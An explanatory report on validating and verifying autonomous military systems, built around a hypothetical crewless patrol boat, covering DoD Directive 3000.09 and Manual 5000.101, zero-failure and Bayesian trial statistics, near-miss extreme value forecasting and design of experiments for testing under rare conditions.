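# Validating and verifying autonomous military and other high-stakes systems for rare and extreme conditions

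## What validation and verification mean for a machine that acts on its own

Before anyone relies on a system, engineers verify that it matches its specification and validate that it does what its users need. The software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as asking "Am I building the product right?" and validation as asking "Am I building the right product?" A system can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if an engine's specification omits cold starts, the engine can meet the specification and still fail to start in January, leaving a lifeboat crew stranded.

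Engineers validated and verified aircraft, reactors and railway signals long before anyone built autonomous machines. Most of those older systems had a person at the controls. An autonomous system has to perceive its surroundings and choose its actions without a person, so testers can no longer rely on many of their old assumptions. This problem is worst for conditions too rare to appear in any trial.

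A hypothetical crewless patrol boat carries cameras, radar and a satellite-navigation receiver, and its software picks out other vessels and sets course and speed. It works in a busy strait among tankers, ferries, fishing boats and occasional kayaks, sometimes in fog, and sometimes while an enemy jams its navigation signal. Above all, it must not hit anyone. Such a boat is plausible. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, mentions Project Whiplash, a reported American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

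Suppose the specification requires the boat to stay 200 metres from every other vessel. Testers can verify this with a range-finder. But the boat could meet the requirement by stopping in the ferry lane whenever traffic thickens, forcing the ferries to swerve. It would then pass verification but fail validation, because no harbour master would want a boat that behaves this way.

A simulation of the boat must be verified and validated separately from the boat itself. To verify the simulation, its programmers confirm that the code correctly computes the intended equations for waves and radar echoes. To validate it, they compare simulated echoes with real ones and judge whether the match is close enough for a stated use. The boat and its simulation can pass or fail independently. For example, a validated simulation may show that the boat is dangerous. Engineers also use the word "model" for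 both a simulation and a trained neural network, so "we validated the model" can mean two unrelated things.

Testing supplies much of the evidence for both checks, and the military divides it into two kinds. Developmental testing happens during design, to find faults and check the system against its specifications. Operational testing has typical users use the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. The two kinds only roughly match Boehm's questions, since a good developmental tester will also notice when the specification is ill-conceived.

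### What leaves with the operator

On a crewed boat, testers can check the radar by seeing whether a contact appears on the screen, because the helmsman decides how to respond. If the screen is empty but he hears a foghorn, he slows down. If the satellite receiver shows the boat on dry land, he ignores it and takes a bearing on the lighthouse. The boat's specification doesn't include these reactions because he learned them through training and years at sea. Without a helmsman, software has to perform each reaction, and one person must specify it and another must test it.

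The Department of Defense's guidebook for its test teams, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), treats the missing operator as a key challenge. The machine has to take in a situation, make sense of it, choose and act by itself, a cycle the military calls the observe-orient-decide-act loop. On the patrol boat, the camera and radar register an object, the software classifies it as a drifting fishing boat, the planner chooses a turn, and the rudder moves. A faultless planner will still steer the boat into danger if the software has mistaken a moving vessel for an anchored one. A trial can also end without a collision because two errors happened to cancel out. The guidebook's methods include "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording the software's internal state as well as the boat's track, so that testers can tell whether a safe result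 came from sound decisions or luck.

Two of the difficulties listed in the Department of Defense guidebook arise because no one is at the helm. Responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and the written requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, untestable, or too broad or narrow. For example, "avoid collisions" is too broad to test, while "turn 30 degrees to starboard for any vessel crossing within 500 metres" is easy to test but can run the boat aground in a narrow channel. Verification against a poor specification proves little, so validation matters more, and it is harder than verification because a user's needs are never fully written down.

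Seafarers have had centuries to learn how people fail, and they have designed watch rotas, licences and procedures around that knowledge. Nobody has comparable experience with how neural networks fail, although a machine does not get tired and so avoids one reason that human helmsmen run aground.

### Failures between two tested points

If a steel bracket holds one tonne and holds three, an engineer can safely assume that it holds two. Such assumptions are less safe for ordinary software, but a programmer can read the code, find the line where the boat's behaviour changes at a visibility of 200 metres, and test on both sides of that threshold. Engineers can't rely on either method for a trained neural network. It is a black-box component, made up of a very large number of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can predict its outputs by reading its design. The result is what the Department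 of Defense guidebook calls "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers. An image-recognition network labels it by multiplying these numbers by weights and adding up the results, layer after layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels the example images correctly, but it puts no direct requirement on images that fall between the examples. If every number in an image changes by one step in 255, a person sees no difference. But if nearly all the changes push the network's sums in the same direction, several hundred thousand tiny effects add up, and the label can flip from "kayak" to "wave". Researchers call images built to cause such errors adversarial examples.

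Salt on the lens usually does less harm than a designed disturbance, because weather doesn't select for the worst possible pattern. Networks in use also handle most in-between images correctly. Still, a network may pass on two frames of the same kayak on the same grey morning and fail on a third that looks to any person like a blend of the two. How similar images look to a person is a poor guide to how similar they are inside the network, so success at two test points supports a weaker claim about the points between them than it would for a bracket.

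### Counting the conditions

Engineers describe a system's operating conditions in two ways. The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which they expect it to perform. For the patrol boat, this might be winds up to 30 knots and visibility down to 200 metres. The operational profile is how often each condition occurs in real use, such as thick fog for two hours in every hundred. A test programme that follows the profile gives a fair picture of ordinary service but spends little time in thick fog.

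"Ragged edge" is an informal name for conditions near or past the limits of what a system was designed, trained or tested for, where performance may drop suddenly. For example, a boat that needs 200 metres to stop can avoid hitting a kayak it detects at 220 metres. If slightly thicker fog reduces the detection distance to 180 metres, the boat cannot stop in time, and its record on clearer mornings would not have revealed the problem. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines robustness as keeping up a level of performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testing for robustness in that sense requires going beyond those intended conditions, where there is often no written requirement to verify against.

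Even inside the envelope, the number of possible conditions grows quickly. Suppose testers describe an encounter at sea by fifteen factors: visibility, wave height, wind, rain, current, sun angle, clutter from the shoreline, the boat's speed, dirt on the lens, the health of the radar, the satellite signal, the radio link, and the type, course and speed of the other vessel. If they divide each factor into five grades, there are 5 to the power of 15 combinations, or about 30.5 billion. Testing them all at one trial a minute, day and night, would take some 58,000 years. A second vessel, with its own type, course and speed, multiplies the total by 125, to about 3.8 trillion. The systems that the Department of Defense guidebook covers also work with people and other machines, in peacetime and in high-intensity combat, and each teammate or threat adds more factors.

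These figures are rough because some combinations are physically impossible, many make no difference to the outcome, and five grades describe fog only crudely. Even so, there are too many combinations to test them all. The number of trials a tester needs is a separate matter and must be worked out statistically from the failure rate in question.

The remedy also depends on why a condition is rare. Some single conditions are rare in themselves, such as volcanic ash on the lens, or ice on the radar mast in a port that sees hard frost once in ten years. Testers can often stage the conditions they think of, in a cold chamber or with a bucket of ash, but they have difficulty with the ones nobody thinks of.

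Other failures occur only when several individually common conditions coincide. Say that fog, a dirty lens, a weak satellite signal, a following sea and an unlit small craft nearby are each present in one hour out of ten. If they occur independently, all five coincide in one hour out of 100,000. A 500-hour trial will most likely never include such an hour, but a fleet of twenty boats, each at sea for 5,000 hours a year, will encounter one about once a year on average. Test designers can cover every pair of grades from all fifteen factors in a few dozen runs, but those runs can miss a failure that requires five conditions at once. Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because fog often forms around dawn, when small fishing boats put out, so the true frequency could be well above one in 100,000.

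An enemy can make rare conditions common. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. An opponent who finds a false signal that leads the boat onto a sandbank will send it every time, so its past frequency does not predict its future frequency. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

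### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. A working group led by Paul Scharre (2023) drafted it, and the Pentagon issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers weapon systems but not unarmed platforms, so it applies to the patrol boat only when the boat carries a weapon.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An armed boat that navigates entirely by itself but fires only at targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Just Security points out that the difference can be purely a matter of policy, since some weapons are technically able to select and engage targets on their own, but their users have a person make the final decision. Evidence from trials in which an operator chose the targets does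 not validate the mode in which software chooses them, even if both modes run the same code.

The Department of Defense directive requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic developmental and operational testing. These must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated against adaptive adversaries and is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. They must also give confidence that it completes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or breaks off or seeks further operator input. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is behaviour nobody designed, and check after every later software change that critical safety features still work. These requirements apply whichever purchasing route a weapon takes. Most kinds of fully autonomous weapon also need approval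 from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline around 3 September. A week after the memorandum, the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was worried a rapid revision might compress testing, verification and validation. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July, and no issued text had come to light by early October, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or met it without yet publishing the text. The memorandum also calls for standardised methods for testing, verifying and validating AI in national security,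 with drafts due for review at the start of October.

The 2023 directive defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it sets no numerical threshold. An unintended engagement is a use of force against something that commanders did not mean to target. On a plain reading, an armed patrol boat that accidentally runs down a kayak has failed to perform as intended, but the accident is not an unintended engagement, so the definition does not cover it.

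There is a case for omitting numbers from the directive because it covers everything from non-lethal devices to missiles and ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of a mistake. A single figure would be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. But two officials can apply it to the same test report and disagree about whether confidence is sufficient, and nothing in the text settles the matter. A programme office must first choose a failure rate it is prepared to defend before it can work out how many trials are enough.

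## How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose the patrol boat's programme office decides it can justify a rate of one collision in 1,000 missions. If the boat hits nothing during testing, the testers need to know how many missions are enough to be confident that the collision rate is no higher than that.

A boat right at the limit collides in 1 mission out of 1,000, so it has a 99.9% chance of completing any single mission safely. If the missions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, its chance of completing two safely is 0.999 × 0.999, and its chance of completing n safely is 0.999 to the power of n. That chance is still about 90% for 100 missions, so 100 missions without a collision are very weak evidence that a boat is safer than the limit. The chance drops just below 5% at 2,995 missions.

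The same reasoning works for any failure rate p and any level of confidence C. A system that fails at rate p gets through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want this probability to be no more than 1 − C, and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 0.95 and p at 0.001, the required number of trials is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. For small failure rates at 95% confidence, 3 divided by p is nearly the same, so ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

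"95% confidence" means only that a boat worse than the standard would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It is easy to misread it as a 95% probability that the boat is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two ideas of confidence have radically different meanings, although people commonly base decisions on either.

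A boat that is safer than the standard requires can still fail this test. One that collides once in 3,000 missions has a third of the collision rate the standard allows, but only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a collision. To have a 95% chance, it would have to collide no more than once in about 58,000 missions. If the testers allow one collision during the trials, they need about 4,740 missions instead of 2,995.

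### Fifteen missions in fog

The 2,995 missions support a claim about the average mission. If the boat meets fog and jamming together in 1 mission out of 200, the trials contain about 15 such missions. Solving the rule for the failure rate gives p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n), the highest rate that n clean trials leave open at confidence C. For 15 trials at 95% confidence, this is about 18%. Even after almost 3,000 clean missions, the testers cannot rule out that the boat hits something on nearly one in five missions that combine fog and jamming.

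| How often the condition occurs | Cases in 2,995 missions | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every mission | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | about 300 | 1% |
| 1 in 200 | about 15 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3 | 63% |

To show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in fog with jamming, testers would need 2,995 missions in those conditions. If they waited for the conditions to occur naturally, they would need 599,000 missions, which would take about 164 years at ten missions a day. They can instead stage the conditions on foggy days, but they would still need 2,995 missions for this combination and another 2,995 for each additional combination.

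A boat with a serious weakness in fog can actually meet the programme office's standard. Suppose a boat collides in one out of ten missions in fog with jamming, and never in other conditions. Over all missions it collides once in 2,000, which is half the rate the standard allows. It has a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 trial missions without a collision. More trials of the same kind would eventually reveal the weakness, but the boat would still meet the standard. If the programme office cares about fog with jamming, it has to set a separate maximum failure rate for those conditions.

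Testers can save effort by running only the hardest cases if a system that passes those will also pass the easier ones. For example, a boat that can avoid a kayak first seen at 100 metres should also be able to avoid one first seen at 150. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this property rationality and found that most of the eight open autopilots for cars they checked lacked it. Most also lacked determinacy, which would let testers assume that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one position can also complete it from each position along the way. Without these properties, testers can't infer from a pass in a hard case that the system would pass the easier ones, so each case needs its own trials.

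### Ultra-reliable software and driverless cars

One collision in 1,000 missions is a lenient standard. Airliner makers must show that catastrophic failures are so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put this at about one failure in a billion flying hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that rate at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

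Requirements of this kind led to Littlewood and Strigini's classic paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). One of its arguments doesn't use confidence levels. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and an assessor knows nothing else about it. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system runs for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s), which is one half when s equals t. So 10,000 hours without failure give even odds of another 10,000, and about one chance in 100,000 of another billion. Bloomfield and Rushby note that to get even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to run the system for a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would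 still take more than a century.

Butler and Finelli (1993) came to the same conclusion about life-critical software. They also considered whether an assessor could get by with less testing by examining how the system is built. For example, if three separately written programs vote on each decision and fail independently, simple multiplication gives a tiny combined failure rate. But confirming that they fail independently, to the required precision, again takes an impractical amount of testing.

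Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars in a RAND Corporation study. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% better would take about 5 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 fatal events and the better cars about 43, and a smaller sample could produce a gap like that by luck. A large commercial fleet can eventually cover such distances in service, but it would already be sharing the road with the public.

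Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, made a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had one crash causing death or serious injury for every 134 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle matches that record takes 401 million miles without such a crash. They called this figure optimistic, since it assumes that crashes occur independently and that the test driving is representative.

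Statistical testing is still useful for modest claims. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, a failure rate of one in a thousand needs only "weak" assurance, and testing can in principle show it directly. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He expected standards to leave such numbers out for that reason, and warned that developers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. His argument seems right for the patrol boat. A few thousand missions are expensive but possible, and it would be odd to skip them because nobody could do the same for an airliner.

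### Trials that count for less than they seem

The zero-failure rule assumes that the system stays the same, and that the trials are independent and match the conditions of later use. All three assumptions are hard to meet for autonomous military systems.

If the boat receives a retrained neural network every month and completes 300 missions in between, no version gets near 2,995 missions, and each version's own record supports a bound of only about 1%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows test results to support a reliability claim only when they come from the same version of the software. The rule is strict, but it is hard to know which old results still hold after a network is retrained. A programme office can freeze the software for the length of the trials, but it then fields a boat whose software is months out of date.

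Trials on the same day tend to resemble each other. Suppose the boat completes its 2,995 missions over 100 days, about 30 a day, with the same sea and radar calibration throughout each day. If those conditions completely determined the result, the testers would effectively have only 100 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 3%. The actual bound lies somewhere between the two. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, which analyzed a nuclear protection system, that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic.

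The trials also have to follow the operational profile, and using the boat a lot doesn't ensure that. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must know the profile, draw their trials from it at random, reproduce the conditions accurately and recognise every failure. For a new kind of boat in a strait where it has never operated, the profile is partly guesswork. The boat with the weakness in fog collides once in 2,000 missions if fog with jamming occurs in 1 mission out of 200, but the same boat collides once in 200 missions if those conditions occur in 1 out of 20.

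An enemy can raise the collision rate further by jamming whenever there is fog, so that the boat collides in one foggy mission out of ten. Against an opponent who can choose the conditions, the average failure rate matters less than the rate in the worst conditions the opponent can create. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, advises testers to move away from fixed lists of attacks that a system must withstand, and instead to estimate how fast an adversary can find a new way to exploit the system and how fast its owners can counter it. This is sensible, but it measures how quickly an organisation can adapt and doesn't give a failure rate for the boat being tested.

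### Starting from what engineers already know

Makers of certified aircraft must rely on more than test hours. They examine how engineers designed and built the system, which gives them confidence before testing begins that it contains few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that earlier confidence, without overstating it, with a record of failure-free tests.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the trials. The trial results then update those probabilities. With few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which hardly anyone can justify. An assessor may be able to defend only a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this boat collides in no more than 1 mission out of 10,000."

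Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The conservative method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the boat meets its standard. When the trials contain no failures, this worst-case prior has just two points. It puts the 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because an unacceptable boat with that rate has the best chance of a clean record. After n clean missions, Bayes' theorem gives:

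confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the prior confidence, ε is the failure rate it refers to, and p is the failure rate the testers want to claim. Each failure-free mission shrinks the second term in the denominator faster than the first, so confidence in that claim rises.

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the patrol boat meets its standard reaches 95% confidence after 830 clean missions. One who starts at 50% needs 3,270, and one who starts at 10% needs 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. The 275 million fatality-free miles needed fall to 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rise to 476 million if the assessor starts at 10%.

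The result therefore depends much on the prior, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many proved, after long service, to be as good as their engineers believed. Failure-free runs in simulation can then strengthen the figure, to the extent that assessors trust the simulation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, add that assessors can use formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities, as American nuclear risk studies have done. If several values of θ are defensible, assessors should repeat the calculation with each.

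A strong prior is hard to justify for a trained neural network. Confidence in an airliner comes from a thorough understanding of its inner workings, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for neural networks. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the 90% confidence rests partly on simpler safety equipment that doesn't use machine learning and can stop the car. A prior about ordinary missions also doesn't cover fog with jamming. Even a justified 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 for that condition would lower the bound after 15 clean missions only from 18% to about 5%.

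The conservative method requires far more evidence once failures have occurred. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 fatal events. Supporting the claim that it is 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles under the classical calculation and 79 billion under the conservative method, even with the strong prior. Salako and Muhammad show that the details of a failure also matter. Suppose a safety monitor makes a single mistake after a long clean record. If an assessor knows only that it made some mistake, more clean operation can restore the lost confidence. If the assessor also knows that the mistake was a false alarm, the worst-case assumption is that a good monitor never raises one, unless there is evidence that even good monitors sometimes do. Under that assumption, confidence falls to zero and no amount of clean operation restores it. The first assessor can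 regain confidence only because the record omits the type of mistake.

A long run of failure-free trials can also lower confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who has some doubt about whether the trials are independent. The model has one probability for a failure on any trial and a separate probability that one failure follows another. In the baseline case, confidence rises with each failure-free trial up to a peak and then falls, because even a good system should fail eventually. If it never does, the assessor has to consider that the trials may be too easy or that the testers' equipment may be missing failures.

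Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the assessor believes the system might be completely free of faults, but it may level off too low. Suppose the assessor is 70% confident that there are no faults and 10% confident that the trials are positively correlated. In Salako and Zhao's formula, confidence then approaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many trials the system completes without failing. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to check the trials and, as a result, put the probability of correlation below about 4%.

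Conservative inference can also reuse old results after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a driverless car moving from winter to summer traffic in the same city. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. A patrol boat that has finished its summer trials faces the opposite change, and no sensible assessor would be 90% confident that winter is no more dangerous than summer.

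Zhao and colleagues applied similar mathematics to a new city or a new software version. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new one is no worse needs another 19 million miles. One who is 80% sure needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The requirement can be higher because the assessor had a strong prior about the old version itself, but has only the comparison with the old version to support the new one.

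A programme office may not need to prove the boat's whole service life at once. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, given 95% prior confidence that a system is free of faults, a given number of hours without failure makes another ten times as many likely. So 10,000 failure-free hours of testing could support 100,000 hours of service, which is one year for a fleet of twenty boats at 5,000 hours each. If that year also passes without failure, it supports the next, a process they call bootstrapping. Koopman objects that this exposes the earliest users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable. For a patrol boat, much of that risk would fall on people in kayaks and fishing boats, who never agreed to take part.

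### Forecasting collisions from near misses

Besides using prior evidence, testers can reduce the number of trials they need by getting more information from each one. The zero-failure rule counts a mission in which the boat clears a kayak by 3 metres the same as one in which it never comes within a kilometre of anything. Extreme value theory uses those distances by fitting a curve to the closest passes and extending it to a distance of zero, where a collision occurs.

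Suppose the boat passes within 50 metres of another vessel in 5% of its missions. For each of these near misses, let y be how far inside the 50-metre line the boat came, so that a pass at 30 metres has a y of 20. For a wide range of distributions, the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(coming at least y metres inside the line) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

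The formula applies to missions that have crossed the line. The scale σ describes how quickly passes become rarer as they get closer, and the shape ξ describes the tail further out. When ξ is negative, there is a closest possible pass. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). When ξ is positive, very close passes are more common than when it is zero.

A collision corresponds to y = 50. With a scale of 10 metres and a shape of −0.1, the formula gives (1 − 0.5)^10, or about 0.001. Multiplying by the 5% of missions that cross the line gives about 5 collisions in 100,000 missions. With a shape of zero, the same near misses give about 34 collisions.

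| Tail shape ξ | Collisions forecast in 100,000 missions |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | about 5 |
| 0 | about 34 |
| 0.1 | about 87 |

All four forecasts meet the standard of one collision in 1,000 missions, which supports the method. But if the standard were 1 in 10,000, the boat would pass with a shape of −0.1 and fail with a shape of zero, and testers would have trouble telling those shapes apart. The 2,995 trial missions contain about 150 near misses, and the usual error formula, (1 + ξ)/√k for k near misses, gives a standard error of about 0.07. An estimate of −0.1 is therefore compatible with a true shape between about −0.24 and 0.04. Even with the scale fixed at 10 metres, the forecast across that range runs from no collisions to about 50 in 100,000 missions. To narrow the margin of error to ±0.05, the testers would need around 1,250 near misses and 25,000 missions.

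Recent tests of such forecasts come from road traffic. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of traffic sensing, Anis and colleagues (2025) used perception data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A follow-up in 2026 added near misses with roadside structures and extended the estimates to whole corridors. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses near misses from simulated traffic, measured by time to collision (how soon two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed). A time of zero counts as a crash. The paper also cites earlier studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequencies more accurately than regression models.

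That is encouraging for roads, where ordinary drivers produce both near misses and crashes in much the same way. The patrol boat's collisions may have a different cause from its near misses. If most of its near misses occur because it turns a little late, a tester can use them to estimate how often it might turn much too late, but not how often it fails to detect a kayak at all, which could be the main danger in thick fog. A tester could fit a separate curve to the missions in fog with jamming, but if 5% of those missions produce a pass within 50 metres, the 15 in the trials will include fewer than one such mission on average.

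## Live trials and what they have found

Testers who want to know what makes the patrol boat fail can stage fog and jamming together instead of waiting for them to coincide. These trials can show which conditions cause failures, but they don't give the boat's overall collision rate, because hard conditions are far more common in them than in service.

### Choosing the runs

Testers start by listing the factors that might change the result and choosing a few levels of each. For example, visibility might be clear or foggy, the satellite signal normal or jammed, and the camera lens clean or dirty, which makes eight combinations. In each run the boat approaches a dummy kayak, and the testers measure how close it comes.

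Design of experiments is a branch of statistics for choosing combinations of test conditions so that every run gives information about several factors at once. Starting with a clear day, a normal signal and a clean lens, and then changing one factor at a time, takes four runs, none of which combines fog with jamming. Pentagon regulations require test teams to use scientific techniques like design of experiments, according to the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing.

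Say that the boat passes the dummy at 60 metres unless fog and jamming coincide, when it passes at 20, and that dirt on the lens makes no difference. The testers don't know this. They choose four of the eight combinations, so that any two conditions from different factors occur together exactly once:

| Visibility | Satellite signal | Lens | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Normal | Dirty | 60 m |
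| Foggy | Normal | Clean | 60 m |
| Clear | Jammed | Clean | 60 m |
| Foggy | Jammed | Dirty | 20 m |

Analysts estimate the effect of a factor by subtracting the average distance at one level from the average at the other. The two runs with a dirty lens average 40 metres and the two with a clean lens average 60, so dirt appears to reduce the distance by 20 metres. Fog and jamming each appear to reduce it by 20 metres as well. The dirt appears to have an effect only because the lens happened to be dirty in the one run that combined fog and jamming, a problem statisticians call confounding. A programme office that trusted the result might buy a lens wiper and fail to fix the real fault.

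The other four runs resolve the ambiguity. Over all eight, the boat averages 50 metres with either lens, and the two runs with both fog and jamming stand out at 20 metres. The guidebook recommends this kind of sequential testing, where each round builds on the results of the last. With fifteen factors, a design of a few dozen runs has to assume that interactions among several factors have little effect, which is often reasonable for ordinary performance but less so near the system's limits.

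Real distances also vary from run to run. If their standard deviation is 15 metres, the standard error of an effect estimated from N runs is 2 × 15 / √N. With eight runs this is about 11 metres, so an apparent effect of 20 metres could be due to chance. Repeating each combination four times, for a total of 32 runs, reduces the standard error to about 5 metres.

Testers should put the runs in random order, so that the tide or the time of day doesn't vary with one of the factors. They can switch a jammer on and off as the order requires, but they have to wait for fog. They will probably do all the foggy runs on one or two mornings, and anything else specific to those mornings will look like an effect of fog. The guidebook tells planners to allow for such limits, but no analysis can fully correct for them.

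### Stopping the machine and scoring it

A person or a device must be able to stop the machine during a trial. In a boat trial, for example, a safety pilot might ride aboard, or a tester in a chase boat might hold an emergency stop button. Testers can also use runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor that takes over when the boat nears a safety limit. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, such a monitor lets testers try more aggressive manoeuvres than they would otherwise risk.

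Every intervention leaves the results incomplete. If the safety pilot takes the wheel 80 metres from the dummy, testers don't learn whether the boat would have turned at 70. They can count every takeover as a failure, but this can make the software look worse than it is if the pilot tends to intervene early. They can also replay the approach in a simulation to see what the software would have done, but then the score depends on the simulation. Testers should settle the scoring rule before the trial so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they want.

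To find out why a run went badly, testers can compare the logs from cognitive instrumentation with a record of what was really there. Suppose the boat passes the dummy at 20 metres. If the dummy is visible in the camera frame but missing from the boat's internal picture, the perception software failed. If the internal picture includes the dummy but the planner still chose too small a turn, the planner failed. The logs can also help testers distinguish a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a broken sensor.

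This recording costs money and can produce more data than the team can analyse. It also works less well for neural networks. Testers may learn from the log that the network labelled the dummy as a wave, but not why, and they may need other tools to explain the mistake.

Testers need a standard to judge whether a distance of 20 metres is good enough. The guidebook suggests using trained human operators as a baseline, so the testers could put a helmsman through the same runs. If he slows down in fog and passes at 55 metres, the software is clearly worse. A fair comparison isn't always possible, because some tasks have no established human standard and others need an expert to judge the performance. For a boat working alongside ferries, how it turns may matter as much as the distance, since a late swerve can alarm a ferry captain even when it leaves plenty of room.

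### What Manual 5000.101 requires

Operational testers long had little guidance for systems that use AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, had not yet published formal guidance for testing AI either. One of its officials told the study committee that the office's trusted test designs were not sufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements.

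The committee also described how the Air Force traditionally tested aircraft in two phases. An aircraft had to pass developmental testing before operational testing, and if it failed operational testing, it returned to the first phase. The committee found that the line between the phases is unclear for AI, which engineers keep retraining as conditions change. It recommended a small operational test, possibly in simulation, before each substantial update to a system on which lives or missions depend.

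DOT&E filled the gap in guidance with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. In July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War (the Department of Defense's newer title), still showed the manual as current, with no recorded changes.

The manual requires operational testers to evaluate the AI inside the complete system, together with the people who use it. For the patrol boat, a good score by the image-recognition network on a set of photographs would not be enough. Testers also need a separate set of test data that they never share with the developers. It must include examples unlike the training data, to show how the system performs when conditions change. The companion survivability tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make it err.

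The manual requires test plans to account for surroundings that may push the system outside its expected limits. Testers must gather evidence for the whole range of operating conditions and assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it exceeds those limits. But programmes are expected to use simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", so testers don't have to stage every combination of fog, jamming and heavy traffic at sea.

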